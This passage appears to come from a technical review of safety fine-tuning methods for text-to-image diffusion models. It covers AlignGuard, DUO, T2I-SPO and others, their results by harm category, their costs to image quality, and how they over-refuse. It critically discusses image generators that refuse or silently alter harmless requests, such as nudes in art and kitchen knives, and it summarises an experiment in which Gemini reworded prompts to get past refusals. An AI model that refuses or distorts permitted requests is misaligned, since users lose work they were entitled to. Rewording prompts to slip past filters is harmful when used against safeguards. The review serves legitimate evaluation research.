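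### Which harms remain?

On CoProV2, the merged LoRA leaves so little flagged content that the differences between categories mean very little. I2P is more informative, and Poppi and colleagues report its results by category. They generated five images from each prompt and checked them in two ways, with the usual combination of NudeNet and Q16 and with LlavaGuard, a multimodal language model that judges images against a written safety policy. The table shows the percentage of images flagged for Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after AlignGuard.

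| Category | NudeNet and Q16, before | After | LlavaGuard, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40.5 | 14.2 | 16.1 | 3.3 |
| Harassment | 32.4 | 12.9 | 16.6 | 5.6 |
| Violence | 42.0 | 13.0 | 33.4 | 10.3 |
| Self-harm | 40.0 | 11.4 | 19.7 | 2.5 |
| Sexual content | 24.1 | 5.0 | 44.7 | 11.5 |
| Shocking content | 50.8 | 13.7 | 28.0 | 4.5 |
| Illegal activity | 36.7 | 9.3 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| All | 38.1 | 11.4 | 24.8 | 6.1 |

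Both checks show a large fall in unsafe images in every category, but sexual content is the smallest remaining problem according to NudeNet and Q16 and the largest according to LlavaGuard. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, whereas a language model such as LlavaGuard can also flag a suggestive scene in which everyone is partly dressed. This may explain much of the difference.

Harassment fell least by both measures (60% and 66%), possibly because a picture of harassment, unlike a bloody one, often has no single element to remove. On Stable Diffusion XL, harassment again fell least according to LlavaGuard (76%), but it fell most according to NudeNet and Q16 (84%). The detectors disagree too much for anyone to rank the categories with much confidence yet.

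For Stable Diffusion XL after AlignGuard, NudeNet and Q16 flagged the most pictures for shocking content (12.3%), self-harm (11.6%) and violence (9.7%). *SPOT* (2026), which presents a rival method, shows only selected examples, but they fit these results fairly well. In them, AlignGuard on the same model still produced unsafe pictures for violence, shocking content and illegal activity.

Poppi and colleagues also asked people to compare AlignGuard's pictures with ShieldCLIP's, and the result is a reason to be careful with all these percentages. Twenty annotators made 400 comparisons on prompts from ViSUv2, choosing the safer picture or declaring a tie. With ties split equally between the two methods, AlignGuard received 10.2% of the preferences. Ties therefore made up at most 20.4% of the comparisons, so the annotators judged ShieldCLIP's picture safer in at least 79.6% of them.

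Yet on prompts from the same set, NudeNet and Q16 flagged only 2.8% of AlignGuard's pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 1.0% of ShieldCLIP's. If the detectors caught everything that bothers people, nearly all the comparisons should have been ties. Either AlignGuard's pictures contain a lot of mildly disturbing content that the detectors miss, or the annotators chose the picture they liked better overall.

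### Hateful pictures of particular groups

A low IP in the hate category shows little about racist caricatures or mockery of disabled people. One of Liu and colleagues' sample prompts for hate describes extremists slaughtering people in the street, and a detector would flag that picture for its violence. *DETONATE*, which Kaippilly Mana, Borah and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, deals with hateful content more directly.

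They searched public platforms for slurs and other keywords to collect about 25,000 hateful posts about race, gender or disability, which they used as prompts. For each post, they generated ten pictures with models such as Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney. Vision-language models and two human annotators then labelled the pictures that were visibly hateful even without the prompt. The vision-language models and the annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). A picture that was not hateful became the preferred image, and a hateful one the rejected image.

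The two pictures in each pair may have only the prompt in common, so they are not strictly matched. The collection contains 25,000 prompts, which would give 25,000 pairs at one pair per prompt, but Kaippilly Mana and colleagues report about 100,000. They also say they tested the models on 25,000 held-out prompts, as many as the whole collection contains, so some of the test prompts may have appeared in training.

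Their method, DPO-Kernels, adds a second comparison to the usual preference score. It asks whether the numerical representation of the safe picture is closer to that of the prompt than the unsafe picture's is:

extra term = γ × log[κ(prompt, safe picture) / κ(prompt, unsafe picture)]

The constant γ sets the weight of the term, and κ is a kernel, a function that measures similarity. In the version that worked best, κ = e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two representations and σ is a constant. The extra term is then γ × (d_unsafe² − d_safe²)/2σ². For example, it is 1.5γ when σ = 1, d_safe = 1 and d_unsafe = 2. Rewarding closeness to the prompt is an odd choice when the prompt is a hateful post, because the hateful picture will often be the closer match.

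Before preference training, Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.31 on a toxicity measure where lower is better. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO reduced the score to 0.19, and the best version of DPO-Kernels reduced it to 0.12. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two methods reduced the score from 0.28 to 0.17 and 0.11, respectively. Diffusion-DPO, which uses no kernels, therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the reduction that DPO-Kernels did. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues did not include AlignGuard in the comparison.

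It is also unclear which formula produced the best scores. Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025), in a longer preprint that lists the first author under a shorter name, apply the kernel to the preference score itself. With the kernel above, that would give the highest value to a model with no preference between the two pictures. The conference paper has a different formula but exactly the same results. According to the preprint, the method takes up to three or four times as much computation as standard DPO.

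The conference paper reports separate results for race, gender and disability only on the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which is higher when the model's internal activity differs more clearly between safe and unsafe pictures. For disability, the AQI rose from 0.16 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO to 0.77 with the best version of DPO-Kernels. But the AQI can rise a lot without a large drop in hateful pictures. In one version on Stable Diffusion XL, the overall AQI rose from 0.28 to 0.76 while toxicity fell only from 0.19 to 0.16. The AQI scores therefore aren't enough to tell whether the training protects disabled people as well as it protects people targeted for their race or gender.

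## What happens to image quality and prompt-following?

In ordinary training, the caption describes the picture, so a diffusion model gets better at predicting noise by using every word of the caption. AlignGuard's alignment term instead pairs the picture of the clean shirt with the prompt about blood. Ideally, the network learns to ignore only the word "blood". But it could also learn to give less weight to anything a prompt says about shirts, or to the prompt as a whole. A user who asks for a shirt covered in paint might then get a clean one. Liu and colleagues add a second term to the loss to counter this risk.

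Fu and colleagues found that training can also damage image quality when the errors on both pictures in a pair rise. DUO doesn't train on mismatched captions, but it still needs a safeguard against this loss of quality.

### The same preference under the safe prompt

AlignGuard's second term, the consistency term, uses the same two pictures with the safe prompt:

consistency term = Diffusion-DPO loss for (safe picture preferred, unsafe picture rejected, safe prompt)

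total loss = alignment term + consistency term

This time, the preferred picture is the one that matches the prompt. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without this term.

| Training | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Alignment term only | 0.16 | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Both terms | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

Without the consistency term, CLIPScore falls by 2.74 points, and with it by 1.20. The increase in FID shrinks from 5.05 to 1.19. (The paper's text describes the effect on both scores the wrong way round, but the table supports its conclusion that the term helps.)

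It is not obvious why the term works so well, because it doesn't reward the network for using the prompt. The preferred picture is the same under both prompts, so a network could lower both terms by favouring the safe picture whatever the prompt. The benefit probably arises because half of the training now pairs the preferred picture with an accurate description, which makes the network less likely to learn to discount the prompt.

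The same feature may explain why a term meant to protect quality also reduced unsafe output. With both terms, training pushes the network away from the bloodstained picture, whatever the prompt. But if Liu and colleagues tested the alignment term alone on a single LoRA, some of the difference in the table would come from the missing safety experts.

Like any preference loss, the consistency term can fall even if the model gets worse at drawing both pictures in a pair. It also covers only the safe prompts in the training pairs, so it does not directly protect performance on other prompts, such as a request for five blue bicycles.

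### What AlignGuard costs

Liu and colleagues measured FID and CLIPScore on 3,000 COCO captions for all three models.

| Model | FID before | FID after | CLIPScore before | CLIPScore after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.77 | 70.96 | 33.52 | 32.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 70.45 | 71.99 | 34.99 | 34.13 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 68.90 | 75.20 | 35.60 | 34.67 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard did less damage than the other three methods compared. Safe Latent Diffusion came close, with an FID of 71.45 and a CLIPScore of 32.24, while ESD-u's CLIPScore fell by almost four points.

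FID rose about five times as much on Stable Diffusion XL as on version 1.5, although CLIPScore fell slightly less. The pictures still fit their captions about as well as before, but as a group they look less like COCO photographs. They may have become less varied. Liu and colleagues used LPIPS to measure the differences between outputs in 2,100 pairs, where a higher score means more variety. The score stayed at 0.71 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but fell from 0.62 to 0.59 on Stable Diffusion XL. The drop is small, and a shift in style could also raise FID.

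In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the losses in image quality and prompt-following depended on the LoRA size and merging settings. The standard version uses a LoRA rank of 4 and 100 Co-Merge prompts.

| Setting | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Experts averaged with Model Soups | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 |
| Co-Merge with 10 prompts | 0.08 | 70.73 | 33.35 |
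| Rank 2 | 0.08 | 68.68 | 32.87 |
| Standard | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| Rank 8 | 0.03 | 73.42 | 31.91 |
| Rank 16 | 0.03 | 77.67 | 30.99 |

Using 10 prompts instead of 100 for Co-Merge avoids nearly all of the loss in CLIPScore and raises IP by only 0.01. Using 50 prompts gives almost the same result as using 10. The 1.2-point loss is therefore specific to one merged model, and a developer who cared more about prompt-following could have chosen another.

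Larger LoRAs make the model safer at first, but they also reduce quality more. Going from rank 8 to rank 16 doesn't reduce IP further, but it raises FID by more than four points and lowers CLIPScore by almost another point.

A large loss in prompt-following can come with only a small change in FID. When Liu and colleagues trained models on a tenth, a quarter and half of the data, the CLIPScores were about 27, well below the 30.78 of the model without the consistency term. But the FIDs, between 71.91 and 72.87, were less than two points worse than the standard model's.

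### Holding the first round in place

Park and colleagues protect ordinary pictures by comparing the trained model directly with the original. Their output-preserving term is:

output-preserving term = ‖reference model's estimate for pure noise − trained model's estimate for pure noise‖²

They multiply it by a constant λ and add it to the preference loss. Their combined formula has a minus sign in front of this term, which must be a misprint because it would reward the model for moving away from the original. Unlike the preference loss, this term is calculated from one model output at a time. It is zero only if the trained model's estimate is the same as the original's, so the model can't bring it to zero by getting equally worse at two pictures.

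The term applies only to pure noise, the starting point of every picture. Pure noise contains no trace of a naked body or a wound, so there is nothing unsafe for the term to preserve. If the term also applied to partly denoised pictures, it would make the model keep its original way of finishing a naked figure, which DUO is meant to remove.

The early rounds settle the layout, so keeping the first estimate unchanged should start each picture off in the same direction as before. The term doesn't directly protect the later rounds, which fill in the detail. Park and colleagues measure preservation as one minus LPIPS, and the term suits this score because two pictures with the same layout will tend to score well.

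They report the effect of removing the term only in plots and sample pictures. At a similar defence success rate against one attack, Ring-A-Bell, the models with the term stayed much closer to the original model, especially when β was small. At the same β, pictures made from COCO captions became unrecognisable without the term but remained plausible with it. The term evidently improves the pictures as well as the score, but the size of the benefit is unclear without exact numbers.

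### How β affects quality in DUO

Park and colleagues trained DUO with β set to 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 to measure the trade-off between safety and preservation. For nudity, lowering β at first made the model much safer while changing its pictures little. Below a certain point, further reductions added little safety, and the pictures quickly became less like the original model's. They recommend β = 500 against attackers who can only submit prompts, and β = 250 against attackers who have the weights. Repeating the training with four random seeds gave similar trade-off curves.

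They also measured FID and CLIPScore on about 30,000 COCO captions. The table includes ESD, UCE and SPM, an erasure method that trains very small adapters.

| Model | FID, nudity removed | CLIPScore, nudity removed | FID, violence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untrained | 13.52 | 30.95 | 13.52 |
| ESD | 14.07 | 30.00 | 16.87 |
| UCE | 13.95 | 30.89 | 14.04 |
| SPM | 14.05 | 30.84 | 13.53 |
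| DUO, β = 1,000 | – | – | 13.37 |
| DUO, β = 500 | 13.65 | 19.88 (probably a misprint) | 18.28 |
| DUO, β = 250 | 13.59 | 30.84 | – |

The CLIPScore of 19.88 is almost certainly wrong. It would mean that the pictures had little to do with their captions, as happened when Liu's group gave ESD-u all 723 concepts and its CLIPScore fell to 19. But FID also rose sharply in that case, and here it is nearly unchanged. Even the model with β = 250, which has more freedom to move away from the original, scores 30.84, and Park and colleagues describe DUO's scores as comparable to those of the other methods. One possibility is that 19.88 is a misprint of 29.88.

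Removing nudity therefore does little damage by these measures. Violence is riskier to remove: at β = 1,000, FID is slightly better than the untrained model's, but at β = 500 it is nearly five points worse and higher than ESD's. One likely reason is that DUO merges four LoRAs to remove violence, so the changes to the network add up. Park and colleagues also found training on violence less stable. Because they also double the learning rate when they halve β, some of the damage may come from larger training steps.

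The test on Stable Diffusion 3 uses the same learning rate for every β, so it separates the effect of β from that of the learning rate. A larger β still kept the pictures closer to the original model's. FID, where lower is better, was 21.83 for the original model, 21.26 with β = 500 and 20.49 with β = 250, so it improved more with the smaller β, which gives the model more freedom to change. This is possible because FID compares generated pictures with real photographs, not with the original model's output.

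COCO captions rarely describe anything similar to what DUO removes, so Park and colleagues also generated 128 images for each of several harmless subjects that resemble unsafe ones. After removing violence, they prompted for ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam, and used LPIPS to measure how much the images differed from the original model's. For one of these foods, DUO's average difference was 0.18 or 0.28, depending on the setting, which was far less than ESD's 0.58 but more than SPM's 0.11.

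### Adding quality to the reward

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, blame the loss of quality on preference training that considers only safety. This is the first version of the paper that introduced the LibraAlign pairs, and the revised version calls the method T2I-SPO. Their criticism of AlignGuard is that a model which learns only to prefer safe pictures has no reason to keep them attractive or faithful to the prompt. As a remedy, they label their pairs by a combined reward:

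reward = quality score − λ × safety cost

Here the quality score is PickScore, λ is 0.15, and the picture with the higher reward becomes the preferred one.

The reward only determines which picture in each pair is preferred. The training loss is ordinary Diffusion-DPO, which doesn't take into account how large the difference in reward is. In most pairs of a harmful and a safe picture, the safe one is presumably preferred, as it would be in AlignGuard. In the 2,495 pairs where both pictures are safe, the costs should be nearly equal, so quality determines the preference. T2I-SPO may therefore be close to safety training with some general quality training mixed in. This mixture could improve the results even if the combined reward rarely changes a label.

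The results of testing different λ values fit this account. Detectors flagged more pictures generated from I2P prompts when λ was small, and CLIPScore on COCO captions fell when it was very large. Ruan and colleagues note that a very large λ reduces the method to training on safety alone. With a large λ, tiny differences in safety cost would determine which of two harmless pictures was preferred, making the quality pairs nearly useless.

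T2I-SPO also gives extra attention to pairs that the model is slow to learn. For each pair, the program records the loss at the last m training steps and calculates the average fall per step:

average fall = (oldest recorded loss − latest loss) / (m − 1)

Ruan and colleagues write the fall in loss as a sum over all the steps, but every term cancels except the oldest and latest losses. A pair counts as hard if its fall stays below 0.2 times the batch average. If the average fall is 0.010, for example, the limit is 0.002. The program then tries several alterations to the two pictures, such as sharpening or colour shifts, and picks the one that changes the gradient most. It adds the altered pair to the current batch and keeps the original for later training.

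The loss on a pair depends heavily on the random noise level at each step, so the difference between two recorded losses is only a rough guide to how hard the pair is. Some pairs may look hard only because the last noise level was difficult. With this mechanism, the training loss fell faster and ended lower. But a lower preference loss doesn't guarantee safer or better pictures, and in the main text Ruan and colleagues judge the mechanism only by its effect on the loss.

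### Does T2I-SPO preserve quality better than AlignGuard?

Ruan and colleagues tested both methods on three sets of harmless prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Besides CLIPScore, they used ImageReward, a model that predicts how much people will like a picture for a given prompt, and an aesthetic score, which is based on the picture alone. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| Prompts | Score | Untrained | AlignGuard | T2I-SPO |
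|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | CLIPScore | 27.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| | ImageReward | 0.161 | −0.106 | 0.282 |
| | Aesthetic score | 5.43 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| HPD | CLIPScore | 29.4 | 27.6 | 28.8 |
| | ImageReward | 0.130 | −0.080 | 0.233 |
| | Aesthetic score | 5.60 | 5.63 | 5.60 |
| DrawBench | CLIPScore | 26.8 | 26.0 | 26.5 |
| | ImageReward | −0.014 | −0.168 | 0.032 |
| | Aesthetic score | 5.22 | 5.28 | 5.27 |

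AlignGuard's images are as attractive as the untrained model's, or slightly more so, but they match their prompts less well, as one would expect from training on mismatched prompts. CLIPScore falls by 0.8 to 1.8 points, which is consistent with the 1.2-point drop Liu and colleagues found on COCO captions.

T2I-SPO's CLIPScore drops less than AlignGuard's, and its ImageReward is higher than even the untrained model's. Neither score was used to label its training pairs, so this is good evidence that it does less harm to ordinary images. But the untrained model is too easy a baseline, because T2I-SPO's training included 2,495 pairs chosen for quality, which would probably have raised ImageReward without any safety training. A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained only on those pairs would be a better baseline, because any difference from it would be due to the safety training.

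Unlike AlignGuard, T2I-SPO also uses edited pairs. Its learning rate is more than a hundred times lower, though it trains for 15,000 steps instead of 2,000. Adding the quality pairs to AlignGuard's training would show how much those pairs contribute.

### A score designed by the winners

To judge safety and quality together, Ruan and colleagues propose the Unified Alignment Score, or UAScore:

UAScore = ½ × σ(PickScore − 19.31) + ½ × σ(−2.62 − safety cost)

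The function σ is the one from the preference loss. The two constants are the average scores of an untrained model, so a model that matches those averages gets 0.5. The table shows results on the full I2P set, whose prompts are unsafe.

| Model | Flagged pictures | PickScore | Safety cost | UAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.49% | 19.56 | −4.21 | 0.696 |
| AlignGuard | 13.18% | 18.94 | −6.14 | 0.690 |
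| T2I-SPO | 17.07% | 19.61 | −7.73 | 0.784 |

By this score, AlignGuard is slightly worse than no safety training, even though it cuts the share of flagged pictures by almost two thirds. This is because σ flattens out, and the model already scores 0.83 out of 1 for safety without safety training, compared with 0.97 for AlignGuard. After halving, this improvement adds 0.070 to AlignGuard's score, while the 0.62 fall in PickScore subtracts 0.077. PickScore also accounts for nearly nine tenths of T2I-SPO's lead over AlignGuard.

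PickScore is a questionable measure of quality here because it takes the prompt into account. If the prompt asks for a bloodstained shirt, a picture that leaves out the blood fits it less well and may lose points for doing what the training intended. Both halves of UAScore come from the models that chose the preferred pictures for T2I-SPO, so T2I-SPO's designers trained it on nearly the same test they use to rank it first. T2I-SPO has the advantage of having learned from the cost model's labels, even if the cost model is neutral in the sense Ruan and colleagues argue, that it doesn't depend on any particular training method.

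T2I-SPO does better on sexual content by independent measures as well. On the sexual prompts in I2P, the usual detectors flagged 4.4% of its pictures, compared with 10.5% of AlignGuard's and 31.9% of the untrained model's. NudeNet counted 43 exposed body parts for T2I-SPO, 137 for AlignGuard and 485 for the untrained model. Its safety advantage is clear for nudity but, judging by the detectors, doesn't extend to all seven categories combined.

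### Details that the usual scores miss

None of these scores measures whether a picture has the right number of dogs or puts the red book under the blue one. Yousaf and colleagues list twelve safety methods whose developers judged ordinary performance mainly with FID or CLIPScore, and AlignGuard is one of them. In one of their examples, the safer model's picture lacks a requested detail but gets a higher CLIPScore than the original model's picture.

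The TIFA test checks such details with questions about each picture. The main results cover other kinds of methods, but an appendix includes AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1. With AlignGuard, the model's overall score fell from 79.1 to 75.9. Scores fell most on questions about activities (72.3 to 66.9), followed by those about materials (87.6 to 83.3), while the score for counting rose slightly (69.7 to 70.8).

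AlignGuard loses less than the 4.7 points DES loses on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but enough for users to notice. A net of roughly one answer in thirty changed from right to wrong. The drop for activities may be related to the training pairs, since removing a fight or an assault from a scene usually means changing what the people are doing. No one has tested this explanation.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the problem to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the text encoder makes from prompts. Prompts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. In their account, safety training disturbs this order in two ways, which they call "semantic collapse". The embeddings crowd together, and prompts get new neighbours, so that a prompt about a cat might move close to "three golden retrievers". They measure the crowding by the spread:

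spread = average of ‖z − z̄‖²

Here z is the embedding of a prompt, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average embedding. If every prompt had the same embedding, the spread would be zero. After training with DES, the spread was 0.80 of its original value, and the question types that lost the most spread tended to have the largest drops in TIFA. For food, the spread fell to 0.68 of its original value.

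Their remedy, SAGE, adds two terms to the DES loss:

spread term = max(0, original spread − spread after training)

neighbour term = 1 − correlation between the similarities of neighbouring prompts before and after training

The spread term penalises crowding but allows the embeddings to move further apart. The neighbour term compares each harmless prompt with the 15 that were closest to it in the original encoder, and is smallest when their order of similarity stays the same. Used alone, the neighbour term could restore the connections that lead to unsafe pictures. Yousaf and colleagues therefore shift the new embeddings towards "nudity" before calculating it, so that the order has to hold even after the shift. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAGE raised the TIFA score from 71.6 with DES to 75.4, close to the original model's 76.3, and was almost as safe as DES.

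This remedy doesn't work for AlignGuard or DUO, because both train the denoising network and leave the text encoder, and therefore the embeddings, unchanged. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE doesn't apply to such methods. Their diagnosis also can't explain AlignGuard's lower TIFA score, because its embeddings haven't collapsed. The problem must be in how the denoising network uses them. Damage of this kind can be severe: MACE, which also changes the denoising network, scores only 62.6 on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

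On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE scored 75.7, slightly below AlignGuard, but resisted attacks better. DUO was not part of the comparison. At β = 250, DUO's CLIPScore after removing nudity was only 0.11 below the original model's. This is encouraging, but nobody has yet checked DUO's images for missing objects, wrong colours or altered actions.

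## When does the model alter harmless requests?

An image generator trained on matched pairs never declines a request, so if it is too cautious, it alters harmless ones. A museum that asks for a classical nude gets a draped figure, a medical student who asks for a drawing of an open abdomen gets a surgeon talking to a patient, and a cook who asks for a knife on a chopping board gets only the board. When a language model over-refuses, by contrast, the user can see that it has declined.

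Over-refusal in an image generator trained to prefer safe images means leaving out or replacing something that a harmless prompt asked for and that the model would have drawn before that training. The comparison matters because Stable Diffusion often leaves things out even without the training.

### Similar looks and missing context

Park and colleagues admit in their conclusion that DUO may affect harmless things that look too much like what it removes. The loss shows why. In the street scene, let B again be the change in error from the man and the street, and S the change from the clean shirt. Now split the change from the bloodstained shirt into two parts, R for the red stain and W for whatever shows that the stain is blood, such as a wound. For the usual matched pair:

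d_safe − d_unsafe = (B + S) − (B + R + W) = S − R − W

The man and the street cancel because they are in both pictures, but the red stain is in only one. A rise in R lowers the loss exactly as much as the same rise in W, so forgetting red stains in general lowers it as much as forgetting wounds. Nothing in the pair indicates that a user might want a picture of a shirt with ketchup on it.

Bare skin raises the same problem. Ruan and colleagues break down NudeNet's detections by body part for images generated from the sexual prompts in I2P.

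| Exposed body parts | Untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignGuard | T2I-SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breasts, genitals and buttocks | 210 | 30 | 4 |
| Feet, bellies and armpits | 275 | 107 | 39 |

Both methods also remove a large share of the feet, bellies and armpits. This is partly unavoidable, since dressing a naked person also covers the belly, but the result suggests that the models have learned to cover people up, which would be a problem for anyone who wants a picture of a swimmer. Every hidden armpit also counts as a gain in safety, so a developer who relies on the count will favour an over-cautious model. The proportions are similar in *AEGIS* (2026), which presents another kind of defence and where feet, bellies and armpits make up 130 of the 252 detections for untrained Stable Diffusion 1.4.

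The other cause is that whether an object is harmful can depend on context. A knife is harmless in a kitchen but harmful in a scene of harassment. Liu and colleagues, who give this example, don't report whether the trained model still draws kitchen knives. Their training pairs could easily teach it to avoid them, because if knives appear in many of the rejected pictures and few of the preferred ones, leaving knives out is a simple way to lower the loss.

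In principle, a network can learn to tell a kitchen scene from an assault because they look different. But the same picture can sometimes have both harmless and harmful uses. An accurate drawing of an open abdomen could be a textbook plate or something a bully sends to a classmate, and no pair of pictures can teach a network to distinguish those uses. A prompt can state the purpose, which gives AlignGuard some chance of learning the distinction, but DUO leaves the prompt out of its loss.

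### The "Sleeping Venus"

If a user asks for a picture like Giorgione's *Sleeping Venus*, a painting of a reclining nude goddess from about 1510, a model trained only for safety may return a poor picture that ignores the request. Ruan and colleagues call this the "Sleeping Venus Dilemma" and attribute it to the model never having been trained to weigh artistic value against nudity. They illustrate the loss of quality with selected pictures but don't measure how often it happens, either for famous paintings or for nudes in art generally.

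T2I-SPO weighs quality against safety when it picks the preferred picture, but this may not help much with a request for a Renaissance painting of Venus. Its cost model scores the picture without the prompt, so the request can't affect the score. T2I-SPO also removes more nudity than AlignGuard, as the table shows. It may well produce a high-quality picture of a clothed Venus, which isn't what the user asked for.

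The usual safety tests count a bland substitute as a success, even when the prompt may be harmless. Yousaf and colleagues' examples of unsafe prompts include a request for a painting of the goddess Venus and another, from I2P, for a picture in the style of Bouguereau, a nineteenth-century French painter, of an assassin striking his victim. They blank out a word in the Venus prompt, so that request may not be innocent, but the assassin prompt could easily come from someone illustrating a historical novel. Part of the fall in the inappropriate probability (IP) may therefore be over-refusal, though nobody has worked out how much.

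### Why COCO can't reveal the problem

Most harmless prompts in these experiments are COCO captions, and few of those are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Suppose that 30 of 3,000 captions are close to it, and that training lowers the model's CLIPScore by five points on each of them. The average over all captions would fall by only 30 × 5 / 3,000 = 0.05. AlignGuard's average fell by 1.20 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so even a complete failure on the difficult captions would change the average too little to notice. COCO includes kitchens with knives, for example, but the average doesn't show whether the trained model still draws the knives.

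Park and colleagues' test on ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam is much closer to what is needed. But it covers only three foods, and under LPIPS an image in which the ketchup bottle has moved to the left could score worse than one in which the ketchup has turned into mustard.

### A benchmark for refusals

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first large benchmark of over-refusal in text-to-image models. It has 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in nine categories that include violence, sexual content, privacy and copyright. One is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game *Minecraft*.

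For seven categories, Cheng and colleagues started from harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, Gemini wrote the prompts directly. Gemini then removed any prompts it judged harmful. In a check of 100 prompts per category, people agreed that more than 92% of the prompts Gemini had kept were harmless. The researchers then gave each prompt to Chameleon-7B, an open model, eight times and kept those it refused often enough. They also had Gemini make harmful versions of 1,800 of the prompts, of which 1,785 remained after checking.

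They tested five systems on the smaller set of 1,800 harmless prompts and on the harmful versions. For DALL-E 3 on the web, they used 100 prompts per category. A response to a harmful prompt counts as safe if the system refuses or if at least two of three vision-language models classify the picture as harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
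| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, web version | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Systems that respond more safely to harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two is 0.898 across systems and broad categories, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Averages reported by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this trade-off is not fixed, although they call it fundamental. The developer version of DALL-E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and responded safely to more of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues credit its text filter, which uses a language model.

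Refusal rates for harmless prompts vary widely by category. Imagen 3 refused 68% of the harmless prompts about sexual content, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of those about violence. For illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro and the web version of DALL-E 3 both refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. In one pair of prompts, a video-game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes led to a refusal, while the same planning in a real warehouse did not.

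None of the five is a model trained on matched pairs. Cheng and colleagues left out fine-tuned models, arguing that such methods usually address only isolated problems. They cite AlignGuard, under its old name, as one of the fine-tuning methods, but it covers 723 concepts in seven categories and so hardly fits that description.

*OVERT* would not detect harmless requests that AlignGuard or DUO altered, because it counts a refusal only if the system returns no picture or a completely masked one. Both would score 0% on over-refusal even if they added clothes to every nude and left every battlefield empty. Their substitutes for harmful requests would count as safe responses, so they would appear to avoid the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. A fairer test would check whether each picture contains what the harmless prompt describes, and count only the cases in which the model drew it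 before preference training but not after. Nobody seems to have published such a test for AlignGuard or DUO.

In a smaller experiment in *OVERT*, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini reword harmless prompts so that image generators would accept them. The web version of DALL-E 3 then refused 3% of the prompts about illegal activities, down from 74%, but people who compared the old and new prompts found that only 44% had kept their meaning. For sexual content, refusals fell from 36.5% to 7%, and 66% of the prompts kept their meaning. Rewording had partly replaced visible refusals with silent changes to the requests, which a count of refusals alone would not show.

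### Whose standard do the pairs encode?

Each preference pair reflects a judgement about what is unsafe. Language models made most of these judgements for AlignGuard, and the developers made them for DUO. After training, the same judgements apply to every user, whether a child or a trauma surgeon.

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) object to this single standard in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Some of their sample prompts show that it can be debatable. They class a zombie wandering the streets as shocking content, and people in a subway station laughing at an overweight man as hate. A horror film could need the first picture, and a campaign against bullying could need the second.

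Their method, PSA, makes the preference depend on the user. They invented 1,000 users by combining attributes such as age, gender, religion, and mental and physical health, and had GPT-4.1-mini infer which kinds of content each would ban or allow. This covers seven categories, including violence, self-harm, sexuality and propaganda. Three others, among them illegal activity, are not open to personal choice. The resulting dataset, Sage, has 44,100 preference pairs, with pictures generated by FLUX.1-dev. The label on each pair follows this rule:

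| Prompt | User's attitude to the concept | Preferred picture |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Any | Safe |
| Unsafe | Bans it | Safe |
| Unsafe | Allows it | Unsafe |

The first two rows match AlignGuard's two loss terms, and the third reverses the label. The loss is ordinary Diffusion-DPO, except that the network also receives the user's profile as a list of 4,096 numbers. Added attention layers process the profile alongside the prompt, while the original network stays fixed. Generating a picture takes about 6% longer.

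Lei and colleagues tested five profiles, from L1, a 35-year-old man who bans only non-consensual content, to L5, a five-year-old girl who bans all seven categories. The table gives IP.

| Model | SD 1.5, Sage prompts | SD 1.5, I2P | SDXL, Sage prompts | SDXL, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.505 | 0.380 | 0.580 | 0.312 |
| AlignGuard, retrained on Sage | 0.430 | 0.326 | 0.465 | 0.296 |
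| PSA, L1 (permissive) | 0.256 | 0.175 | 0.390 | 0.183 |
| PSA, L5 (strictest) | 0.203 | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.051 |

The comparison with AlignGuard is hard to trust because AlignGuard's IP of 0.326 on I2P is about three times the value that Liu and colleagues reported and Poppi and colleagues confirmed. Lei and colleagues don't say whether the retraining included the pairs with reversed labels but no profile to explain them. If it did, AlignGuard would have received contradictory instructions.

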